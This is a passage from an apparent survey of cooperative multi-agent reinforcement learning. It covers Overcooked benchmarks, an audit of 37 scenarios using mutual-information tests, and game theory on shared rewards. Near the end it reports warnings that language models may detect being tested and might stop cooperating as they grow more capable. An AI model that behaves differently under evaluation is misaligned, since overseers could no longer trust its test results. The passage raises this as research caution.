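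Benintendi and colleagues tested only one OvercookedV2 kitchen, the simple Demo Cook layout. MATE averaged 132 points there in cross-play, compared with 125 for training with a large entropy bonus, 117 for Other-Play and 104 for ordinary self-play. The earlier study reported much lower scores for Other-Play (47) and self-play (36). Benintendi and colleagues attribute most of Other-Play's improvement to a new format that centres each agent's view on that agent. The original format showed the view within a map of the whole kitchen, which let agents form conventions about fixed places.

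Other-Play thus gained about 70 points from the new format, while MATE added only about 15 more. The comparison left out state augmentation, which had scored 112 with the old format. MATE also gives agents an extra channel, since each partner has to share what its network is focusing on. The researchers haven't tested whether MATE helps agents work with people.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studied how cooks agree on a recipe during play, using a different multi-recipe version of Overcooked. The cooks can make any of three salads, but every salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen, so they must choose the same salad without talking. If both cooks try to adapt, they can keep choosing different salads, for instance if each switches to the one the other chose last time.

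Biswas and colleagues prepare an agent for this by training in stages. They first write partners with fixed strategies, then train a set of agents to adapt to them. They freeze these agents, which still respond to what a partner does but no longer learn, and train the final agent with them. The final agent learned to wait for its partner in some cases and to take the initiative in others. In a study with 25 people, agents trained this way completed the task more often than those trained with the comparison methods, and people found them more responsive.

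Biswas and colleagues compare the stages to levels of theory of mind, because the final agent practises with partners that themselves adapt to others. But the agent could have learned useful rules, such as waiting when the partner seems undecided, without representing what the partner believes.

### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

The experiments above mostly change the partner but keep the kitchen familiar. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) changes both. Agents train in generated kitchens and then play in the five standard layouts, which they have never seen. Another 32 test kitchens include rotated, mirrored and narrower versions of a simple room, where much the same strategy should work.

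The researchers chose the training kitchens in four ways: drawing them at random, replaying kitchens that seemed useful for learning, making small edits to existing kitchens, and training another program to design them, a method called PAIRED. With the best network, agents trained with PAIRED averaged only 13.1 points in the standard kitchens. Agents trained on random kitchens averaged 4.2, and those trained with the other two methods averaged less than 1. Agents with the same network that trained directly on the five test layouts scored 216.8, so the network could learn the task.

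About a quarter of the random training kitchens were impossible to solve, and many others required long, inefficient routes. The PAIRED agents did best in simple kitchens and struggled with narrow corridors and distant ingredients. They delivered at least two soups in only 14.6% of games in the standard kitchens, even when paired with copies of themselves. With unfamiliar partners, they often did only slightly better than an agent acting at random.

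Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained Jha and colleagues' agents, which learned through self-play in varied kitchens. These agents averaged 0.46 points in the 32 additional kitchens. Zhang and colleagues had more success when they varied both the kitchens and the partners during training. Their agent outscored Jha and colleagues' agent in 100 generated kitchens that neither had trained in, while agents trained on a single layout failed there. But the generator rearranges the standard layouts, so these kitchens probably resembled the training kitchens more closely than Ruhdorfer and colleagues' did.

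A low score in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge is weak evidence about coordination, because an agent that rarely makes soup with a copy of itself hasn't learned the basic task well enough for us to test how it adapts to an unfamiliar partner. Even a high score wouldn't show how the agent understood its partner. Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge that the challenge doesn't explicitly test whether agents reason about their partners' beliefs or intentions.

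## An audit of 37 benchmark scenarios

Agents can do well on a benchmark without the skills it was meant to test. For example, fixed scripts can win SMAC battles. To look for this problem, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained agents in 37 scenarios and checked whether memory improved the agents' scores and whether their actions depended on one another. In theory, a Dec-POMDP can require agents to infer hidden facts from past observations and coordinate with teammates who have seen different things. The audit tests how far trained agents do this.

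### The scenarios

The audit includes two-player Hanabi, the five original Overcooked kitchens and 11 OvercookedV2 kitchens. The other 20 scenarios come from the particle worlds, MaBrax and SMAX.

The particle worlds, or Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE), are small tasks in which agents move on a flat surface under simple physics. In Speaker-Listener, a speaker that can't move observes which landmark is the goal and must guide a listener there through a narrow message channel. In Simple Reference, both agents move, each observes the other's goal, and they have a wider channel. In Simple Spread, the agents must cover different landmarks without sending messages.

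In MaBrax, several agents share one simulated robot and try to move it forward. Each agent controls some of the robot's joints and senses the angles and speeds of those joints and neighbouring ones.

*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) introduced SMAX, an approximate copy of SMAC that runs much faster because it doesn't need the StarCraft II program. SMAX leaves out some units, such as Medivacs and Colossi, and its enemy script searches for the learning team instead of walking to a fixed place. The audit uses nine maps with fixed starting positions and three with random armies and positions, like those in SMACv2. In the random battles neither side has a built-in advantage, so a team could win half of them by copying the enemy's script.

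### Measuring information

Most of the tests in the audit use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, the measure of randomness that appeared earlier, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains for someone who knows $Y$. If an agent goes left half the time and right half the time, its choice has one bit of entropy, like a coin toss. A lamp carries one bit of information about that choice if the agent always goes left when the lamp is red and right when it is green, and no information if the agent ignores it.

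Two agents that both follow the lamp always move together, although neither responds to the other. The audit therefore uses conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, which measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ when $Z$ is already known. If the state of the lamp is known, one agent's move gives no further information about the other's. Tessera and colleagues divide each result by the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known, so the measures run from 0 to 1.

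The researchers trained agents with independent PPO and MAPPO, with and without memory, ten times each. In the original Overcooked they used only independent PPO, because the cooks see everything. Each agent had its own network, whereas the units in most SMAC experiments share one.

The first test compares scores. For each run with memory there is a matching run without it, and the gain is

$$\Delta = J(\pi_{\text{memory}}) - J(\pi_{\text{no memory}})$$

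Memory counts as helpful if the gain from it is statistically significant and the agent's history carries information about its action that its current observation does not.

The second test measures whether a teammate's private information helps to predict an agent's action. For agents $i$ and $j$,

$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = I(\tau^i, O^i;\, A^j \mid \tau^j, O^j)$$

where $\tau$ is what an agent has seen and done so far, $O$ is its current observation and $A$ is its current action. A high value means that someone who knew everything $j$ had seen could still predict $j$'s action better by finding out what $i$ had seen.

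The third test measures coupling between actions at the same moment:

$$\text{AA} = I(A^i; A^j \mid O^i, O^j)$$

This value is high when two agents alternate between left and right in step from memory alone, because their current observations don't explain why their moves match.

The last test measures influence over time, averaged over the $T$ steps of a game:

$$\text{DAI}_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau^i_{t-1};\, A^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1})$$

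This is high if $i$'s past helps to predict what $j$ does next, beyond what $j$'s own past reveals.

Mutual information estimated from limited data can be above zero even when the variables are unrelated. To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled the order of each agent's actions within each game and repeated the calculation. They counted a dependence only if the real value exceeded the average for the shuffled data. For the three tests based only on information, a scenario passed if any agent under any training method showed the dependence, so it is easier to pass than to fail.

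### Results

These are the numbers of scenarios that passed each test:

| Suite | Scenarios | Memory helps | Teammate's information predicts actions | Same-moment coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle worlds | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, fixed starts | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, random starts | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
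| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios, and 12 of those were in SMAX. The particle worlds were the only suite in which every scenario passed every test.

How agents coordinated in the particle worlds depended on who could see what. Influence over time was strongest in Speaker-Listener, where the listener relies on messages. The measure of private information was highest in Simple Spread, where agents can't send messages. But passing all four tests doesn't show that agents reason about each other, because a speaker and listener who train together can simply settle on a code in which each message stands for a landmark.

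In another experiment, Tessera and colleagues added random noise to agents' observations in two of these tasks. Scores fell more in Simple Spread, where actions depended more closely on observations, than in Simple Reference. A team that relies on fixed habits may therefore be less affected by faulty sensors, even if it has more trouble with a new partner.

A teammate's information predicted actions in only one of the original Overcooked kitchens but in nine of the 11 OvercookedV2 kitchens, whose designers hid information from some cooks. Tessera and colleagues take this as evidence that their measure works. Teammates' information also predicted actions on two thirds of the SMAX maps, whether the starts were fixed or random, so SMACv2-style battles don't seem to have made that information matter more.

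Surprisingly, memory didn't help in any OvercookedV2 kitchen. In the Test-Time Protocol kitchens, for example, strangers would need to remember a signal and whether it led to the right dish. But the cooks in the audit had trained together, so they could settle on a code during training instead of working one out during the game.

### Problems with the measures

The audit describes what two standard algorithms learned, and Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that stronger or weaker algorithms might give different results for the same scenario. Memory could help in a game even if these agents failed to use it. In Asymmetric Advantages, one of the original Overcooked kitchens, agents with memory typically scored 220 points lower than agents without it. Since a network can learn to ignore its memory, a loss this large suggests that the networks with memory were harder to train. The same difficulty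 could explain why memory brought no gain in other scenarios.

A scenario can also pass when the dependence is very weak. All five original Overcooked kitchens passed the test for same-moment coupling, but knowing one cook's action removed only about 1–2% of the remaining uncertainty about the other's. The figure for Hanabi was also about 1%, but Hanabi failed because each scenario is compared with its own shuffled data. Hanabi players also take turns, so there is little reason to expect same-moment coupling.

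The measure of private information has a more basic problem. A trained agent chooses its action using its observations, any memory it has, and its own random draws. If the calculation accounts for all of the agent's own information, a teammate's information can't improve the prediction of that action, so the true value should be zero even in a game where the agents badly need to share what they know. In Hanabi, Ana's view of Ben's cards can affect his move only through her actions, which he sees. Hanabi's failure on this test is therefore not evidence that private information is unimportant in the game.

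The measure of history should likewise be zero for agents without memory, because their past can affect their actions only through what they see now. But in the original Coordination Ring kitchen, it was 0.17 for agents without memory and 0.09 for agents with it. Positive values like these presumably arise because the estimates don't fully account for what the agent currently sees. Shuffling doesn't solve this, because it breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations as well as the link to its past.

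Influence over time doesn't have this problem, because the formula leaves out $j$'s current observation, through which $i$'s past can affect $j$. But the influence may be purely physical. In MaBrax, for instance, moving one joint of a robot changes what the agents controlling other joints sense.

Tessera and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased and that borderline results need caution. Their figures for Hanabi show how large the uncertainty can be. In a 2025 paper, they found that an agent's observations carried 69% of the maximum possible information about its actions. In the audit, the figure was 10–14% of the actual entropy of the agent's actions. That entropy can't exceed the maximum, so dividing by it should have given a higher percentage. The comparison of scores with and without memory is more reliable because it doesn't depend on these estimates.

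### Memory in Hanabi

Even the score comparison is weak evidence of whether Hanabi requires memory. Bard and colleagues designed the game's standard software so that each observation includes what past hints revealed. A player who learned three turns ago that its first card was red is still told so now, and is also told that the cards not pointed to aren't red. They wrote that this "removes the memory task from the challenge", and explained that people tend to find remembering cards an uninteresting distraction. Researchers who want to test memory can choose a smaller observation that leaves out this information.

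The audit used JaxMARL's version of Hanabi, and Rutherford and colleagues checked that it reproduces the original software. An agent without memory therefore still has a record of every hint's literal content. It lacks a full record of the choices behind the hints, such as which other moves a partner passed up several turns ago. Memory could help an agent interpret those choices, but the agents in the audit gained no significant advantage from it.

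The Hanabi result also comes from a single two-player scenario with small networks and standard algorithms. The audit didn't include methods designed for Hanabi, such as SAD and Off-Belief Learning, or games with more players. The agents it tested didn't benefit from memory when the software kept notes for them, but better agents might.

### Why memory helps on SMAX

Memory helped on every SMAX map, although agents in the open-loop experiment won many SMAC battles without observing them. These results are compatible because the open-loop agents knew the time step, while a unit in SMAX observes things like health, positions and weapon delays, but not the time step. Without memory, it can't distinguish step 5 from step 50 if the two situations look the same. Memory lets it count the steps, and it could use the count to follow a script.

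The gains from memory fit this explanation. This table compares them with the open-loop results for five maps that appear in both studies:

| Map | Did a script do well in SMAC? | Gain from memory in SMAX |
|---|---|---|
| `2s3z` | Yes | 1.24 |
| `3s5z` | Yes | 1.17 |
| `5m_vs_6m` | No | 0.36 |
| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | No | 0.34 |
| `6h_vs_8z` | No | 0.17 |

Memory helped most on the two maps where a script does well. This evidence is only suggestive, because the maps without a good script are also harder and may have left less room to improve. SMAX also differs from SMAC in ways that could make memory more useful for other reasons. For example, its units have the sight ranges of the ordinary StarCraft II game, so an agent may have to remember an enemy that has moved out of view.

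The gains on the random maps are harder to explain by a script, because the battles start differently each time. Memory probably helps units on those maps keep track of what they have seen. Researchers could separate the two explanations on the fixed maps by giving agents without memory a clock and measuring how much of the gap disappears.

### Agents that see nothing

In an earlier paper, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, the same group (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) took the open-loop idea further by training agents that received no observations, not even the time step or their own past actions.

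They used a game in which four agents each choose an action at every step and predict what the other three will choose. Ordinary agents see what their two neighbours did on the previous step. All four share a reward for correct predictions, so the game seems to require each agent to model the others. These are the average scores:

| Agents | With the partners they trained with | With two fixed partners |
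|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others. A blind agent without memory has the same input at every step, so it can't follow what its partners are doing. It can still predict them if they settle on habits during training, such as nearly always choosing the same action. The agents that could see also mostly ignored their observations. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed fixed rules, every kind of agent lost about half its score or more.

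They then trained new agents alongside two such programs from the start. Each program repeated an action for a few steps before moving on to the next (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, for example), and began every game at a random point in its cycle. An agent couldn't agree on a habit with these partners, so it had to watch them to work out where they were in their cycles. Agents with memory learned to do this, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The same kind of network had ignored its partners when the game didn't require watching them.

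Blind agents also made real progress on some MaBrax robots. Tessera and colleagues argue that when such shortcuts work, researchers should re-evaluate the benchmark rather than the algorithm. Their experiment supports this, though the partners that forced agents to pay attention were simple programs that repeated a fixed cycle. Tracking a cycle requires memory but no beliefs about what a partner knows or wants.

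### Methods that lead on one benchmark

If success depends so much on the details of a game, an algorithm that leads on one benchmark may do badly on others. Many studies test in too few environments to reveal this. Rutherford and colleagues cite a survey of 75 recent papers on multi-agent learning, half of which used only one environment and another 30% only two.

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 algorithms on a wider range of tasks. Some had been among the best on SMAC or Google Research Football, a simulated football game. In both, a learning team plays against a scripted one, but the new tasks had no opponents. They included Overcooked, larger versions of Simple Spread, a robot warehouse, and a foraging game in which agents must find food and collect it together.

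Three of the former leaders, EOI, EMC and MASER, did worse than standard methods on most of these tasks, even though they encourage agents to explore, which should help when rewards are rare. In one foraging task with three agents on a small grid, all three methods scored 0, while QMIX scored 0.94 and MAA2C, a standard actor-critic method, scored 0.98. EOI builds on MAA2C and nearly matched it in Overcooked's Cramped Room layout, scoring 280 to MAA2C's 287. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, EOI scored 1.6 and MAA2C scored 488.

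Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that MASER and EMC struggled because they use estimates of future reward to decide what to explore. When agents almost never receive a reward, those estimates can lead them towards irrelevant goals. But MASER had the best average in one task where agents open doors for each other by standing on pressure plates, and CDS, another former leader, was among the best methods in the warehouse and Simple Spread. CDS encourages agents to behave differently from one another but also has them share useful experience.

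The new algorithms might have done better with more tuning. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used the settings recommended in the original papers, which may suit SMAC or football better than foraging. Training details also matter for standard methods. None of the 11 algorithms learned to play Coordination Ring, where the best scored only 0.13, although the ordinary self-play agents of Gessler and colleagues averaged 214 there. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe their version's rewards as sparse, whereas many Overcooked studies add small rewards for useful steps. Without those extra rewards, a team may deliver too few soups to learn how to make them.

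## What a shared reward removes from a game

All 37 scenarios in the audit give every player the same reward. To see the effect of this choice, we can take a small two-player game in which the players' payoffs differ and give both players the sum of those payoffs instead.

### Three small games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player choosing the row:

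| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gains by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Now give both players the sum:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6 | 5 |
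| **Defect** | 5 | 2 |

With a shared reward, cooperating earns more than defecting whether the other player cooperates (6 rather than 5) or defects (5 rather than 2), so the players no longer face a dilemma.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) distinguishes two motives for defecting. Greed is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, here 5 − 3 = 2. Fear is what a player gains by defecting, rather than cooperating, against a defector, here 1 − 0 = 1. When each player receives the sum of both payoffs, greed becomes −1 and fear becomes −3. Summing removes greed from every two-player dilemma that fits Baumann's definition, which requires mutual cooperation to give each player more than the average of exploiting and being exploited. This means the total is always higher when both players cooperate than when only one does.

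Fear that a partner won't cooperate can survive a shared reward. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, each gets 1 if both hunt the stag, a hare hunter gets 0, and someone who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. If both hunters instead receive the sum of these rewards, each gets 2 if both hunt the stag, −1.2 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A hunter who expects the other to go for a hare should still do the same. Both hunters want the stag, though, so only doubt about each other can stop them from getting it. The predators that QMIX failed to train had a similar problem, since the team received a penalty whenever one of them tried to capture prey alone.

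The third game is Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They get 2 and 1 if both choose Bach, 1 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they go to different concerts. With summed payoffs, each gets 3 at either concert if they go together. They still have to choose the same one, as in the handshake game, but neither has a reason to prefer one concert over the other.

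Baumann points out that an outsider with unlimited rewards to hand out could give the players of any game a shared reward, by adding whatever the others earn to each player's own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outsider would have to hand out 6 points whenever both players cooperated. A benchmark's designer gets the same result without handing out anything extra, by writing a single reward function, but two companies that compete for customers have nobody to set up a shared reward for them.

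### Why a team's best policy is stable

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. With a shared reward, the best joint policy always has this property. Let $\pi^*$ be a joint policy with the highest possible expected reward $J$, and suppose that agent $i$ alone switches to another policy $\pi_i'$. The result is still a joint policy, so

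$$J(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*) \leq J(\pi^*)$$

where $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for the other agents' policies. Since $J$ is also agent $i$'s own expected reward, agent $i$ gains nothing by switching.

The last step fails in the original Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who defects against a cooperator lowers the total from 6 to 5 but raises its own payoff from 3 to 5, so the outcome with the highest total is unstable.

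A team can be stuck in a bad equilibrium even when its members share a reward. In the Stag Hunt with summed payoffs, two hare hunters get 0, and neither can improve on this alone. But both would prefer to hunt the stag together, so neither has to persuade or compensate the other.

A shared reward also makes it clear what counts as a good result. Du and colleagues list several ways to judge a group when rewards differ, including the total, the reward of the worst-off player and the degree of inequality. These measures can conflict. If every player gets the same reward, the total and the worst-off player's reward rise and fall together, and there is no inequality to measure.

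### Common and opposed parts

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show how to split any two-player game into a part in which the players' payoffs are identical and a part in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If $A$ is the table of the first player's payoffs and $B$ the table of the second player's, then

$$(A, B) = \left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right)$$

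There is only one way to do this. If $A = C + Z$ and $B = C - Z$, adding the two equations gives $C = (A+B)/2$ and subtracting them gives $Z = (A-B)/2$. For the first player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the parts are:

| First player | Second player | Payoff | Common part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
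| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the common part, defecting lowers the first player's payoff by 0.5 against a cooperator and by 1.5 against a defector. In the opposed part, it raises the payoff by 2.5 in both cases. The net gain is therefore 2 against a cooperator, which is Baumann's greed, and 1 against a defector, which is Baumann's fear. With a shared reward, $A = B$ and the opposed part is zero, so only the common part remains, and it favours cooperation.

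In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and make $300 and $100. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, they would make $600 and $80. That is $280 more in total, but the second vendor would make $20 less.

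If one company owned both carts, it would send the second one to the airport, but separate owners need a deal. Kalai and Kalai start with the common part, which determines how much the vendors can make together, and take its best outcome, $340 each. They then add what each player can guarantee in the opposed part, which determines how the vendors divide the total. That is $100 for the first vendor and −$100 for the second. The vendors should therefore end up with $440 and $240, so the first pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

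This solution requires a common unit such as money, payments between the players, and agreements they can't break. If one player earned twice as much as the other in every outcome, the opposed part would not be zero, even though the players would never disagree about what to do.

### Promises and threats

Dafoe and colleagues note that better information or communication would not help the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because they already know everything about the game. An unconditional promise to cooperate would not help either, because the other player could still defect and take 5. It would help if a player could make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does. People make such promises credible by signing contracts, staking their reputations or handing the decision to a third party. With summed payoffs, a player can say "I'll cooperate" and be believed, because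 a player who broke that promise would lose a point.

Players can also use commitments against each other. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues cite Schelling's example of a house sale in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*. The buyer is an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months. A seller who knows this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer benefits from being unable to offer more. But if the seller has made a similar commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale.

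Stastny and colleagues compare machine learning systems to these bargainers. A trained policy has a fixed rule for how much to concede, and two policies with incompatible rules may fail to reach a deal. Two teammates may also benefit if one commits first, for instance by setting off towards one of two pots, but neither has any reason to hold out for a larger share.

### Checking for lies

Players with a shared reward may lack a common code, as in the cat-and-dog game, but they have no reason to lie to each other. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed communication between players whose interests differ. In their model, a sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth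 is in. In the most informative equilibrium, the message conveys more when the players' preferences are more similar.

Suppose a worker knows how long a job will take, with anything from 0 to 100 hours equally likely, and a manager sets the deadline. The manager wants the deadline to match the job, while the worker wants ten hours more. Each person's loss grows with the square of the gap between the deadline set and the one they want. If the manager believed exact figures, the worker would always add ten hours, so the manager can't trust an exact figure.

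A worker can be honest when the message is vaguer. Suppose "short" means less than 30 hours and "long" means more. The manager sets the deadline in the middle of each range, at 15 hours for a short job and 65 for a long one. A worker with a 30-hour job wants 40 hours, which is equally far from both deadlines. Workers with shorter jobs therefore prefer to say "short" and workers with longer jobs prefer to say "long", so both groups report honestly.

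With a difference of ten hours, the worker can credibly distinguish at most two ranges. If the difference were two hours, the worker could distinguish up to five. If it were 25 hours or more, talk would convey nothing, and if there were no difference, the worker could state the true figure.

When talk isn't credible, people sometimes go to some trouble to prove what they say. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a good grade in a demanding course, which is evidence of ability because it is hard to fake. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice also gives up some reward so that Bob can learn the truth, but she does this only because they have no code that would let him understand a message from her, which he would believe.

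Players with a shared reward also know what their partners want. Dafoe and colleagues imagine two researchers choosing between two problems. One will work on either problem as long as they work together, while the other strictly prefers the first. If the flexible researcher doesn't know this, they may choose different problems and both lose. Agents that know they share a reward can't fail for this reason, although they may still choose different problems if they haven't agreed on one.

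### Bargaining over shares

In many situations, cooperation can take several forms, and each player prefers a different one. Stastny and colleagues use a version of Bach or Stravinsky in which the players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they differ. If they play repeatedly, they can also alternate. Common standards of fairness recommend different outcomes:

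| Standard | What it maximises | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | 4, 1 |
| Nash | The product of the payoffs | 3, 1.5 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller payoff | 2, 2 |

If both players received the sum of their rewards, each would get 5 for Bach and 4 for Stravinsky, so the team would choose Bach every time. The designer of the reward would have already made the decision that the players would otherwise have to bargain over.

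Stastny and colleagues also trained agents that cooperate by one standard, either utilitarian or inequality-averse, and punish partners who depart from it. Agents from separate training runs did well together if they used the same standard. When a utilitarian agent met an inequality-averse one, both averaged 0, although each was cooperative by its own standard.

In a pure coordination game, an agent can safely adopt whatever its partner prefers. Without a shared reward, a partner could exploit that flexibility. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a protocol in which agents first announce which standards they accept. Agents that accept both standards avoid a breakdown, but a partner that accepts only its favourite always gets that standard.

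*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) uses the term "normative disagreement" for differences over how to choose among outcomes that benefit everyone. It notes that these differences don't arise in purely cooperative games or simple social dilemmas. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, mutual cooperation is the best outcome by all three standards in the table. A test can therefore leave out bargaining even if it gives players separate rewards.

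### Punishment and institutions

If two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, each can threaten to defect forever once the other has defected. Cooperating forever then earns 3 at every step, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 at every later step. If later rewards count less by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \geq 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

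which simplifies to $\gamma \geq 1/2$. The threat works only if the players care enough about the future. With summed payoffs, cooperating is best even in a single round, so there is nothing to deter. A player who punished a cooperating partner by defecting would also cut its own reward from 6 to 5.

Groups often need more than threats made by individuals. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish conventions, which are enough to coordinate players with common interests, from norms, which groups enforce with rewards and sanctions. In a file-sharing network, for example, users may refuse to share with people who don't share their own files. The network may later adopt a formal rule that slows downloads for anyone who contributes too little.

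Enforcing a norm creates what Baumann describes as a second free-rider problem, because each member would rather leave the burden of punishing to someone else. A benchmark with a shared reward can't show whether an agent would keep to a norm when breaking it would earn it more reward, or would accept a personal loss to enforce it.

### What stays hard

Agents that share a reward have no conflict of interest, but they still have to choose between equally good conventions, use information that only some of them have, and adapt to partners they have never played with. A shared reward is also harder to learn from than individual ones because it is hard to work out how much each agent contributed, which is known as the credit-assignment problem.

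Du and colleagues describe one result of a shared reward, the "lazy agent" problem, in which some agents stop trying while their teammates do the work. Unlike a free-rider, a lazy agent typically gains nothing by letting others work, and would earn more if it learned to help.

### How useful common-interest tests are

The best argument for common-interest tests is that people want AI assistants to share their users' goals. Dafoe and colleagues note that if an assistant's preferences are what its user intends, the two have a pure common interest. They call this an edge case among cooperation problems, but a situation that is rare among possible games can still be common in practice. Several agents that work for one company may also share an aim. If they haggled with each other or lied, their design would already be flawed. Even well-designed agents have to coordinate, which is what Hanabi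 and Overcooked test.

Agents often fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict, as SAD agents did with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi and language models did in the cat-and-dog game. Agents with conflicting interests would have these difficulties and others. The common part of Bach or Stravinsky gives each player 1.5 if both choose the same concert and 0 otherwise, so players must also solve a pure coordination problem to do well in the full game.

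Methods developed for simple cases can also be useful in harder ones. Dafoe and colleagues mention counterfactual regret minimisation, which came from research on poker, where players' interests are completely opposed. Researchers later used it to improve play in mixed-motive games. Methods developed for games of pure common interest might carry over too.

Common-interest tests may predict behavior even when interests differ slightly. Du and colleagues imagine footballers who care only about winning until someone offers them a bonus for each goal they score. Suppose that passing gives the team a 60% chance of a goal and shooting gives it a 40% chance. If a team goal is worth 1 to the player with the ball and the personal bonus is worth $b$, passing is worth 0.6 and shooting is worth $0.4(1 + b)$. The player should still pass as long as $b$ is less than 0.5. If the bonus is larger, the player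 should shoot, and teammates can no longer rely on getting the ball.

Researchers have long distinguished between the two kinds of problem. *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments* (Kraus, 1997) recommended different tools for agents that work towards the same goal and for self-motivated agents. For teams, Kraus suggested methods from operations research, such as those for assigning groups of drivers to deliveries, or from physics if there were hundreds of agents. For self-motivated agents that could agree on rules in advance, Kraus recommended game theory.

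One agent may need to cooperate with some agents and bargain with others. In Kraus's example, companies use automated agents to buy and sell goods online. Two agents of the same company are a team, but when one of them trades with another company's agent, each tries to get the better deal.

Kraus also helped build Diplomat, a program that played the board game Diplomacy well against people. Players in Diplomacy form alliances, but they can break promises and give false information. Diplomat therefore looked for agreements that benefited its partner, since a neglected partner might make a better deal elsewhere. The partner also had to believe that Diplomat would benefit, or it would expect Diplomat to break the agreement. Hanabi gives an agent no reason to learn either precaution, because no player can gain by leaving the team.

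Baumann calls the fully cooperative setting "a particularly easy case" that avoids much harder problems of cooperation. "Easy" here means that the players have no conflict to overcome. It can't refer to computation, given the complexity result of Bernstein and colleagues. Baumann still considers such games a step towards cooperative agents, so the disagreement is mostly about how big a step they are.

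The argument about assistants is also incomplete, because an assistant may share its user's aims but will increasingly deal with other people's assistants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a shift from one model serving one user to interactions among many agents and people, and therefore from mostly cooperative to mixed-motive situations. It warns that cooperation could fail disastrously even among aligned agents. For example, two perfectly loyal assistants will compete if their users want the same house. Games with a shared reward also can't test whether alignment has succeeded, because they give each agent the same goal as its partner.

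Some habits that work in a team could do harm when players' rewards differ. An agent that has only ever had partners with the same reward has had no reason to doubt a message or refuse a demand. If the manager in the earlier example believed the worker's figures, every deadline would be ten hours too late. Coordination skills are probably necessary for mixed-motive games, but an agent that learned them only with partners who shared its reward may be easy to exploit.

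Separate rewards don't guarantee a good test either. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that results from the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games are weak evidence of how advanced language models will behave in practice. The models' training data probably included these games, irrelevant changes in wording affect their behaviour, and they may detect that they are being tested. The Foundation suggests testing particular properties across many tasks instead, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when that is to its disadvantage, deceives others or helps to enforce norms. It also warns that a model may cooperate only because it isn't yet very good at pursuing goals, in which case it might stop cooperating as it improves.

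## Melting Pot, a test suite with shared and conflicting interests

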